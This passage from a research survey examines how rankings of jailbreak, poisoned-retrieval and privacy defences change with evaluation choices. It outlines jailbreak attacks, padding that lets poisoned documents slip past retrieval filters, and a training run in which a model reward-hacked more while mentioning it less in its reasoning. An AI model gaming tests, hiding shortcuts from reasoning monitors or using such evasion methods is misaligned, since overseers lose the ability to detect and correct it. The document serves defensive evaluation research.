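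Zhang and colleagues tested whether ECSO, a defence for models that accept images, appears to work better when it is given the original request instead of only the encoded prompt. ECSO has the model check whether its own first answer was harmful. If it was, ECSO replaces the image with a text description and has the model answer again. ECSO does nothing without an image, so Zhang and colleagues attached an irrelevant one to each encoded prompt. They then measured how far attack success fell for seven combinations of commercial model and encoding. On six of the seven, ECSO's apparent benefit was 18 to 60 points larger when it was given the original request. The largest benefit, 63 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, shrank to 3 when ECSO was given only the encoded prompt.

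The two sets of results were collected at different times, and the models may have behaved differently. A rerun of four of the combinations, with both versions collected together, still gave gaps of 23 to 49 points.

They then compared three defences on the two open models. Semantic Smoothing, the paraphrasing defence that did worse than no defence on Phi-4, was one of them. These are the attack success rates for InternVL3, with requests encoded either as Python code or as a problem in formal logic:

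| Defence | Code, original shown | Code, as in use | Logic, original shown | Logic, as in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1% | 48% | 1% | 25% |
| ECSO | 12% | 48% | 26% | 43% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 3% | 2% | 33% | 30% |

On code, WildGuard beats Semantic Smoothing by 2 points when the test reveals the original request and loses by 46 when it doesn't. The same reversal occurs on Pixtral, from a 2-point lead to a 42-point deficit. With only 100 prompts, the 2-point lead is noise, so a tester who only ran the version that reveals the request would see a tie and miss that Semantic Smoothing is far better when the request is hidden. On logic problems, WildGuard stays ahead of Semantic Smoothing in both versions of the test and on both models.

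ECSO and Semantic Smoothing also swap places on the logic problems, with ECSO going from 7 points ahead to 13 points behind. This swap is less clear-cut, because ECSO was tested on prompts that included the irrelevant image and Semantic Smoothing on prompts that did not. Without any defence, InternVL3 failed on 50% of the prompts with the image and 39% of those without it.

### Why the extra information changes the order

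The extra information reverses the order only if it helps the worse defence more than the better one by more than the gap between them. On code, it helps WildGuard by 47 points and hurts Semantic Smoothing by 1, a difference of 48. WildGuard's true deficit, without the information, is 46 points, so the information puts it 2 points ahead.

How much a defence gains from access to the original, unencoded request depends on how it uses that text. WildGuard bases its whole decision on it, and a harmful request is easy to recognise in plain words. Semantic Smoothing paraphrases the encoded prompt, collects answers to the paraphrases and only then uses the request to choose among them. Giving it the original can therefore change which answer it picks, but not what the answers contain.

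ECSO uses the request at three stages, and Zhang and colleagues revealed the original at one stage at a time. They had predicted that this would matter most where the model judges whether its first answer was harmful, but it made no significant difference there. On code, nearly all the effect they could isolate came from the last stage, where the model writes its new answer. Revealing the original only there cut attack success from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. Attack success fell because the model was now answering a plain harmful request, which safety training had already taught it to refuse, instead of a disguised one. The model did not get better at detecting the attack.

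A tester can make this mistake without noticing. ECSO's reference code has a single field for the prompt, so anyone who adapts it to encoded attacks has to choose which version to put there. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark for image attacks stores the original and disguised requests side by side without marking which is which. They read the code of four other test programs but found no other published score inflated in this way.

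## Does the order change with how success is scored?

Changing the judge can nearly reverse a ranking of jailbreaks, though in the study that shows this most clearly, the three attacked models kept the same order under every judge. Among defences, the clearest reversals are between detectors. Which detector ranks first can depend on each one's threshold and on whether the tester counts the harmless material the detectors block.

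### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests for each model. They scored the answers with the refusal-phrase list, the preference-trained classifier and the StrongREJECT scoring guide, which a language model called Qwen3-30B applied. These are the attack success rates (ASR), averaged over the three models:

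| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The first attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and translates the answers back into English. It is the most successful of the eight under the phrase list and the least successful under the scoring guide. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 merely translated the request. When asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, for example, Vicuna returned a garbled version of the instruction. Such an answer contains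 no refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker.

Switching from the phrase list to the scoring guide reverses the order of 20 of the 28 pairs of attacks, or 71%, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings. The classifier's ranking is much closer to the phrase list's, with only 4 pairs reversed, but it also differs from the scoring guide's on 20. The classifier is not always more lenient than the guide, since it scored DeepInception at 0% and the guide scored it at 37.3%.

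Part of the disagreement probably arises because some attacks produced more answers per request than others. The three attacks at the top of the phrase-list column all produced several, and an attack counted as successful if any of its answers lacked a refusal phrase. PAP's first place under the scoring guide also calls for some caution, because Qwen3-30B both wrote PAP's prompts and judged the results. Nguyen and colleagues did not check that judge against human labels or repeat the whole experiment, and they do not claim that any of the differences are statistically significant.

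### The models kept their order

All of those reversals are between attacks. Averaging over the eight attacks instead gives a ranking of the models:

| Model | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |

Llama 2 is safest and Vicuna least safe under all three judges. The scores differ greatly between judges, but a developer choosing among these models would make the same choice whichever judge they used.

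The order is less stable if the tester uses only one attack. Against PAIR, in which a second model keeps revising the prompt, Llama 2 is the safest of the three models under the scoring guide, with an attack success rate of 8%, but the least safe under the classifier, at 60%, compared with 44% for Vicuna and 34% for Qwen3. Averaging over eight attacks hid this reversal because the classifier recorded very few successes against Llama 2 for most of the other attacks.

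### More attempts make the judge matter more

In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues kept the same scoring guide but changed the number of answers allowed for each of two attacks. Rewriting, in which the target model rephrases the request, originally had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had a single answer. Rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception scored 32%.

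They then gave DeepInception five answers and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting's 32-point lead became a 50-point deficit. Gaps this large would be unlikely to arise by chance with 50 requests, though each result comes from a single run. The experiment also can't show how much of the change is due to the number of answers, because rewriting lost four of its five starting points too.

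DeepInception gained less from the extra answers than it would have if every request were equally easy. If each answer had a 32% chance of success on every request, five answers would succeed at least once on 85% of requests. The actual figure was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much easier than others. This kind of unevenness lets success curves cross as the number of answers per request grows.

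Another experiment used no jailbreak. Llama 2 answered the 50 requests in their original wording, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. With one answer per request, the ASR had been 0% under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under the phrase list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the scoring guide. An informal manual review put it at about 42%. Some of the answers that the automated judges counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

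The judges agreed completely at a budget of one answer and differed by up to 50 points at a budget of 100. False alarms accumulate as more answers are drawn, so a tester who compares defences at large budgets needs a much more accurate judge than one who draws a single answer.

### What follows for ranking defences

Nguyen and colleagues did not test any defences, but their figures show how a judge could change which one looks best. Imagine a filter that blocks every request in a low-resource language, and another that blocks every persuasive rewrite from PAP. Each leaves the other seven attacks untouched. The average ASR over the eight attacks would be:

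| | Refusal phrases | Scoring guide |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 68.3% | 26.8% |
| Filter for low-resource languages | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| Filter for persuasive rewrites | 60.6% | 20.3% |

The language filter ranks first when success is scored with the phrase list, but it is almost worthless under the scoring guide because the attack it blocks hardly ever produced useful help.

A defence can also change the judge's error rate by changing the kind of answer the model gives. For instance, SmoothLLM's random character swaps could lead a model to answer a different question from the one asked. A judge that only checks for a list of refusal phrases would count that answer as a successful attack, but would correctly count another defence's plain refusals as failed attacks.

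### Six judges against human labels

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The first contains 400 answers from four models, including refusals. The second contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with refusals removed. The second set is harder to judge because every answer has some content, and the judge has to decide whether it is what the attacker wanted. Human labellers counted 73 of the 330 as successes.

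Five of the six judges need a general-purpose language model. Mu gave all five the same one so that differences between them would come from their procedures. The sixth, from HarmBench, is a classifier built for judging.

JADES agreed most often with the human labels on both sets. It splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It matched the labels on 92.3% of the first set, followed by the StrongREJECT guide with 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier with 88.3%. On the second set, JADES matched 95.2% and StrongREJECT 93.0%, with HarmBench again third. JADES's lead over StrongREJECT was modest, at 11 answers on the first set and 7 on the second. JailbreakBench's judge, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse on both.

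Mu's percentages for the second set imply these counts:

| Judge | Real successes counted (of 73) | Failures counted as successes (of 257) | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 25.8% |

The human labels give an ASR of 22.1%. JailbreakBench's figure is less than four points too high because its two kinds of error mostly cancel out. More than a third of the successes it reports are false, and it misses a quarter of the real ones. These errors might not cancel out for a particular defence, and Mu gives error rates only for whole sets of answers.

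Both sets are in English. JADES's developers built the first set, which could favour JADES, but it also came first on the second, which the developers of another of the six judges built. The labels also reflect a choice about what counts as harm. Annotators marked some answers in the first set as partly successful, and Mu counted those as successes. A tester who cared only about complete answers would need different labels and perhaps a different judge.

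### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Many defences are detectors. They give each prompt or document a suspicion score and block anything above a threshold. To summarise a detector in one number, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}})$$

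A tie counts as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The threshold does not appear in the formula, so a detector can have an excellent AUC and still block nothing.

Suppose a detector scores harmless documents between 0.01 and 0.05 and harmful ones at 0.9, and flags anything above 0.5. It makes no errors. An attacker then edits the harmful documents until they score 0.1. They still score higher than every harmless document, so the AUC remains 1, but they are now below the threshold and the detector misses all of them.

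Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found something close to this in defences against poisoned retrieval. Many AI systems look up documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can plant false ones that steer the answer. A filter is meant to remove these before the model reads them.

One of the filters was a scorer that Kumar and Sahaym had trained. At first it caught every poisoned document in a medical collection. When they padded the poisoned documents to a normal length with shuffled words, the scorer's AUC fell only from 1 to 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at the threshold in use. With the threshold reset to block 5% of clean documents, it would have missed 32.1%.

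Short documents in this collection were poisoned, so the scorer had learned to treat short length as a sign of poisoning. Padding a poisoned document therefore made the scorer more likely to miss it. When Kumar and Sahaym removed document length from the scorer's inputs, the miss rate on padded documents fell to 2.6%.

Padding with real sentences from the collection produces a rank reversal between this scorer and RAGuard, a published filter that checks for odd changes in fluency and unusual similarity to the question:

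| | Learned scorer | RAGuard | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.880 | 0.838 | Learned scorer |
| Poison missed at the threshold in use | 98.5% | 51.9% | RAGuard |
| Clean documents blocked at that threshold | 0% | 10.3% | Learned scorer |
| Poison missed if each blocks 5% of clean documents | 57.0% | 69.4% | Learned scorer |

The test used only 40 questions, so the small gap in AUC may be due to chance. The 47-point gap in missed poison is much harder to explain that way. A developer choosing between the filters would get far more protection from RAGuard without changing the thresholds, but one who could reset them might do better with the learned scorer.

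The order by AUC also depends on the padding. RAGuard easily spots shuffled words because they are not fluent, and it caught all the poison padded with them, with an AUC of 1.

### Counting what the detector blocks by mistake

A detector scored only on its miss rate can improve its score by blocking more of everything. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned retrieval and found that 12 did not report how many clean documents the defence blocked at the threshold in use.

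Their own tests show how this omission can change which filter looks better. On a collection of general-knowledge documents, a filter called DRS missed 85.4% of the poison, while a perplexity filter missed all of it, so DRS looks better. But DRS also blocked 15.4% of the clean documents, compared with 0.5% for the perplexity filter. Blocking 15.4% of all documents at random would miss 84.6% of the poison, so DRS did no better than chance. When both filters were set to block 5% of clean documents, the order reversed, with DRS missing 97.0% of the poison and the perplexity filter missing 80.9%.

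On a financial collection, the first stage of a defence called TrustRAG missed 0.9% of the poisoned documents, the lowest rate of any filter in the test, but it also blocked 66.5% of the clean ones. The learned scorer missed 2.5% of the poisoned documents and blocked 1.7% of the clean ones. Almost anyone running a real system would prefer the learned scorer.

When neither detector is better on both counts, the choice depends on the cost of each mistake and on how common attacks are. Let $\pi$ be the share of retrieved documents that are poisoned, and let $\rho$ be the cost of missing one, measured in wrongly blocked clean documents. The expected cost per document is

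$$\rho\,\pi \times \text{miss rate} + (1-\pi)\times \text{false positive rate}$$

For the medical documents padded with real sentences, RAGuard has the lower cost when

$$\rho\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} > \frac{0.103}{0.985-0.519} \approx 0.22$$

If one document in a hundred is poisoned, RAGuard is the better choice when missing a poisoned document is worse than wrongly blocking about 22 clean ones. If one in five is poisoned, RAGuard is better even when missing a poisoned document is slightly less bad than wrongly blocking a clean one.

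The same losses determine where a single detector's threshold should be. If a document has probability $p$ of being poisoned, the expected loss is $\rho p$ from letting it through and $1-p$ from blocking it, so the detector should block when $p$ is at least $1/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho = 20$, that is about 4.8%. Kumar and Sahaym tried this rule on 26 combinations of collection and attack, and in 12 of them it made the same decisions as a threshold of 50%. In five of the 12, $\rho$ was 1, so the two thresholds were identical. In the other seven, no document's score lay between the two thresholds, so the test could not show which was better.

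Some changes to the attack lowered the filters' scores without reordering them much. The original attack on the general-knowledge collection puts the user's question, word for word, at the start of each poisoned document. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question, RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, and most of the other filters' miss rates rose too. But only 3 of the 28 pairs among eight filters changed order at the thresholds in use.

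### One miss in 321

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) based their main score on harmless requests. They wanted to stop a model from helping anyone build a bomb while keeping all its other abilities. To score a classifier, they lowered its threshold until it caught every successful jailbreak, then measured the share of harmless requests it would refuse at that setting. They considered a defence broken if that share was above 5%.

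Their own classifier, CoT-4o, reasons through a checklist and returns a verdict instead of a probability. It missed one of 321 published jailbreaks, which would be a conventional miss rate of 0.3%. But because it has no adjustable threshold, it could catch that one only by refusing everything, so it scored 100%, the worst possible result.

The table gives the share of ordinary requests that each classifier would have to refuse to stop every successful jailbreak:

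| Classifier | Published jailbreaks | PAIR | Prompt injection | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-2, short prompt | 0% | 5.83% | 37.88% | 38.26% |
| HarmBench, Mistral | 0% | 0.35% | 30.68% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama | 0% | 0.25% | 65.09% | 30.56% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| CoT-4o | 100% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

CoT-4o ranks first against prompt injection and random search but last against published jailbreaks. It would also rank last there by miss rate, but by a third of a percentage point instead of 100 points. The stricter metric suits a developer who cannot tolerate any failures, but it makes the ranking depend on the one jailbreak that each classifier scores as least suspicious, so adding or removing one prompt can move a classifier from first to last.

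CoT-4o's good results are partly due to how it was tested. Wang and colleagues revised its prompt while attacking it, and used its verdicts to decide when PAIR had fooled one of the other classifiers. They relied on people to decide which jailbreaks had really succeeded. If a test used an automated judge instead, a developer could get a perfect score by installing the same judge as a filter, which would block exactly the answers the test counts as harmful.

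Refusal training has the same trade-off, but no threshold to adjust. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on mixtures of jailbreaks and ordinary requests, in which jailbreaks made up 11%, 15% and 16% of the data. A larger share of jailbreaks made the model harder to jailbreak but more likely to refuse harmless requests. The 16% version would rank first if only resistance to jailbreaks were measured.

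### Fewer mentions, more shortcuts

A metric can also reverse the order because it measures what a model writes about its behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. During training, models sometimes learn to take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Models that reason in writing often mention the shortcut, so developers can look for it in the reasoning.

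*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

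If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A tester who searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would judge the model safer at the end of the run than at the start, while one who examined the solutions would judge it less safe.

In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, although two runs are limited evidence.

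## Do privacy defences keep their order when the most exposed people are measured?

Privacy defences can change rank when a tester looks at the people who are easiest to identify instead of averaging over everyone in the training data. In the clearest re-test, 9 of 15 pairs of defences reversed order, and the one that had looked most private came second to last. A stronger attack alone may not change the ranking. When researchers used one on unlearning methods but still averaged over all the records, the order stayed much the same.

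### How a membership inference test works

In some datasets, being included is itself sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that your record was in the training data learns your diagnosis.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a game. The tester trains a model on a random sample of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker queries the model and guesses which kind it received.

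The simplest attack relies on models usually making smaller errors on records they trained on. The attacker measures the model's error on a record, called the loss, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. On an image classifier, this attack was right 60% of the time. But it could not confidently identify any member, because even among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should have been surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that the image was not a member.

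### Two defences with opposite rankings

Average accuracy can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a tester compares two defences on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Defence A exposes 1% of members with certainty and hides everyone else completely, so the attacker tosses a coin for the rest. The attacker is right about 50.5% of members and 50% of non-members, for an average of 50.25%. (Guessing "not a member" whenever unsure would raise this to 50.5%.)

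Under Defence B, an attacker cannot identify any member with certainty, but every member's score is shifted slightly. Non-members' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and members' scores follow the same distribution with the mean shifted to 0.251. The best threshold, halfway between the two means, gives an accuracy of 55%.

Now let the attacker wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members. Against A, the attacker identifies the exposed 1% and, by luck, 0.1% of the others, or about 1.1% of members. Against B, the threshold has to rise to 3.09, and the share of members above it is

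$$1-\Phi(3.09-0.251) \approx 0.23\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| | A | B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 50.25% | 55% | A |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.505 | 0.571 | A |
| Members identified, 1% false positive rate | 1.99% | 1.90% | B |
| Members identified, 0.1% false positive rate | 1.10% | 0.23% | B |

At the strictest setting, the attacker identifies 110 members under A and 23 under B, with ten false accusations in each case. At a false positive rate of 1%, the defences are nearly tied, and above about 1.1%, A is safer.

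A company that has promised privacy to each of its customers should prefer B. But B leaks a little about everyone, and an insurer who could profit from weak evidence about thousands of people would learn more from B than from A.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues argued that testers should report the share of members identified at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. One older attack had an accuracy of 59.5% but failed completely at low false positive rates, where another with an accuracy of 53.5% did better. They also built the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which works well by this standard.

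LiRA judges each record against its own history. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, some with the record and some without it. For each one, the attacker takes the model's confidence $p$ in the correct answer, converts it to a score $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits one normal curve to the scores from models that saw the record and another to the rest. The attacker then gets the score $s$ from the model under attack and computes

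$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A large ratio suggests that the model trained on the image. An unusual image might average 4 in models that trained on it and 1 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A score of 3.5 then gives a ratio of about 20. An easy image with the same standard deviations might average 5.1 and 5.0, so a score of 5.2 gives a ratio of 1.015. An attacker with a single score threshold for all images would be more suspicious of the easy one because its score is higher. At low false positive rates, LiRA succeeded about ten times as often as earlier attacks.

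### One record in 50,000

Even at a low false positive rate, the usual score is an average over all members. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the problem with a mock defence called "name and shame", which reveals only whether one particular person was in the training data. With 25,000 members, this raises the share identified by only 0.004 percentage points, so the defence passes the usual test even though that person has no privacy.

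Exposure can be almost as uneven in real data. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall. For the most exposed image, it correctly flagged 99.9% of the models that had trained on it and wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of those that had not.

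Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted canaries, records designed to be about as exposed as the worst real one. The most exposed CIFAR-10 images tend to be mislabelled or odd, such as a ship on land. Using 500 deliberately mislabelled images as canaries, they needed only 64 models to get close to the result for the worst image. The 500 most exposed real images would have given only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

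### Five heuristic defences

Aerni and colleagues re-tested five heuristic defences, meaning defences with no mathematical guarantee:

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the answers in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops training from pushing the loss below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains a final model to copy their predictions, using for each record only the models that never saw it.
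- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images.
- Self-supervised learning learns from images without their labels, then adds a simple classifier. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

They first ran LiRA on ordinary images, as a standard evaluation would. Then they chose canaries to suit each defence and adapted the attack where LiRA seemed a poor fit. The table gives the share of members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate:

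| Defence | Ordinary images, LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100% |

Nine of the 15 pairs of defences reverse order. In three of the nine, the defences were within a point of each other on ordinary images. The other six reversals are much clearer. Data-free distillation, MoCo and RelaxLoss each go from ahead of both SimCLR and SELENA to behind them, with gaps of at least 3.6 points in the ordinary test and 12 in the stronger one. Noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large, because each rate comes from thousands of guesses.

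### Was it the attack or the records?

The stronger test changed both the attack and the records, but we can separate their effects for three of the defences. Both tests used LiRA against RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation, so only the records differed. On mislabelled canaries, LiRA identified 74.1% of members under RelaxLoss, 72.2% under data-free distillation and 13.8% under SELENA. Changing the records was enough to move SELENA from the worst of the three on ordinary images to the best by 58 percentage points.

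SELENA's 52.7% in the table comes from canaries that exploit its weakness. If a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate in the training data, models that saw the mislabelled image may give its wrong label to the duplicate, and the final model learns that label. In this test the duplicate was in the training data only half the time, which limited the attack to about 50%. When Aerni and colleagues always included the duplicate, LiRA identified 99.7% of the members, which would put SELENA last again. They consider that set-up not entirely realistic because they found no such pairs of mislabelled images in CIFAR-10. SELENA's rank therefore depends on which rare records a tester thinks could occur.

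The choice of attack also affected the results for HAMP and self-supervised learning. HAMP scrambles the confidence scores that LiRA needs. An attack that ignored those scores and checked only whether the model correctly classified shifted and flipped copies of an image identified nearly three times as many members, even on ordinary images. Against MoCo, an attack on the features learned from unlabelled images raised the rate on ordinary images from 2.0% to 23.6%, but it required access to the model's internals. A version that used only the model's outputs reached 3.6%, so MoCo's low rank in the stronger test may not apply to a company that keeps its model's internals private.

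### What differential privacy bounds

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training procedure. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of models that training might produce. The procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

If $S$ is the set of models for which an attacker would say "member", this becomes a limit on membership inference:

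$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR}+\delta$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and with $\delta = 10^{-5}$, no attacker can detect a member more than 0.27% of the time if $\varepsilon=1$, or 5.5% if $\varepsilon=4$. At $\varepsilon=8$ the formula gives 298%, which is no limit at all.

These rates are for one fixed record over repeated training runs, and the limit holds for every record in every dataset, so the guarantee covers the most exposed person as well as the average one. "Name and shame" cannot satisfy this guarantee, because the attacker always detects the victim and never makes a false accusation.

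The guarantee protects only one record at a time, so for someone with five records in the data the effective $\varepsilon$ is five times as large. It also doesn't stop an attacker from inferring something about a person from general patterns that the model would have learned without that person's data. With a large $\varepsilon$, the guarantee is too weak to rule out leakage, but the model may still not leak.

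Aerni and colleagues made use of that last point. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can change the model at each training step and adds random noise. The papers that introduced the heuristic defences had compared them only with DP-SGD models that were less than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and accepted values of $\varepsilon$ in the thousands or far higher, which guarantee nothing:

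| DP-SGD model's accuracy | Ordinary images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|
| 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

The least accurate version of DP-SGD beat every heuristic defence in both tests, but the version with 91.1% accuracy swapped places with data-free distillation. On ordinary images, data-free distillation looked more private (1.3% leakage against 2.2%) and more accurate (92.4%), so a developer would have had no reason to choose DP-SGD. On canaries, data-free distillation leaked 72.2%, against 9.5% for DP-SGD.

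DP-SGD's lead disappears when a developer needs more accuracy. The version with 91.8% accuracy did worse on canaries than SELENA, which was about 93% accurate. The results come from a single dataset. Because DP-SGD had no meaningful privacy guarantee in these tests, its low attack success rates show only how well it resisted the attacks that Aerni and colleagues tried.

### Unlearning methods mostly kept their order

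Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, tested unlearning methods with a stronger attack. The attacker tries to distinguish records the model has unlearned from records it was never trained on. A common version of the attack applies one rule to every record. Their version adapts LiRA to judge each record separately, using shadow models that were trained on the record and then made to unlearn it.

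They trained 256 image classifiers and had each one unlearn 40 sets of 200 images, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. Against the two best methods, SCRUB and SPARSITY, the common attack was less than 55% accurate. The per-record attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the common attack were 54% accurate, the per-record attack would be 58% to 62% accurate.

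The methods nevertheless ranked in a similar order under both attacks. This is a level shift, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that an attack that needs little compute may be enough to tell which of two unlearning methods is better, though it would not reliably show whether either is good enough. When they fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on invented private facts and tried two simple unlearning methods, neither hid those facts from the per-record attack.

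Both attacks were scored by average accuracy, which may be why the order held. Every method left some records more exposed than before unlearning. One of them, NegGrad+, also increased the exposure of nearly 70% of the records the model was supposed to keep. Hayes and colleagues did not rank the methods by their most exposed records, so the order might change under that measure.

### Does ordinary good training protect people?

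Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that researchers have overstated the danger by attacking models that fit their training data too closely. They compared three ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| | Original recipe | Less overfitting | Less overfitting, pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members identified, 0.1% false positive rate | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
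| AUC | 0.765 | 0.658 | 0.566 |
| Model accuracy | 93.6% | 94.1% | 97.0% |

The three recipes rank in the same order on both privacy measures, including on CIFAR-100, a harder set of images. The most private recipe is also the most accurate. A developer choosing among the three could use either privacy measure.

These rates are still averages over all members, so a rate of 0.5% suggests low risk for most people in the data but gives little evidence about the most exposed person. HAMP and MoCo also had low rates on ordinary images, about 2%, but their rates on canaries were 28.5% and 65.0%.

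Jebreel and colleagues also found that the most exposed records vary between training runs. They repeated the same training 12 times with different random seeds and set LiRA to a false positive rate of 0.001%. It flagged 4,833 images in at least one run, but only 367 in all 12. If a tester identifies the most exposed people in one run and compares defences only on them, the next run may expose others. Planted canaries avoid this problem because the tester decides in advance which records to check.

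An accusation is also less likely to be correct when few of the candidates are members. Suppose 1% of candidates are members and the attacker accepts a 0.1% false positive rate. In the invented example, only about 10% of the people flagged would be members under defence A, and about 2% under B. The attacker could still name A's fully exposed members with certainty by flagging nobody else. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) checked 61 combinations of attack and dataset, assuming that 10% of candidates were members. At least 95% of the accusations were correct in only 16 of those combinations.

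### Strong attacks on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on language models because the attacker has to train many of them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When models were trained for one pass over a dataset suited to their size, LiRA beat guessing but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Its AUC against the largest model was 0.553. Training for ten passes raised its AUC against a 140-million-parameter model to 0.797.

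The experiments did not compare defences, but limiting the number of passes over the training data is one way to reduce memorisation, and its apparent benefit depended on the metric. For a 44-million-parameter model, the attack's AUC rose from 0.628 after the first pass to 0.744 after the second, which suggests that stopping after one pass is more private. At very low false positive rates, however, the attack did slightly worse after the second pass, which suggests the opposite. Success rates in that range vary a lot between training runs, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal.

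An attacker may be unable to recover the text of a member that LiRA can identify. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were members. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of those. A ranking based on membership inference may therefore not carry over to extraction, so a developer worried about a model reproducing private text would need to test for that directly.

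### Newer defences and adapted attacks

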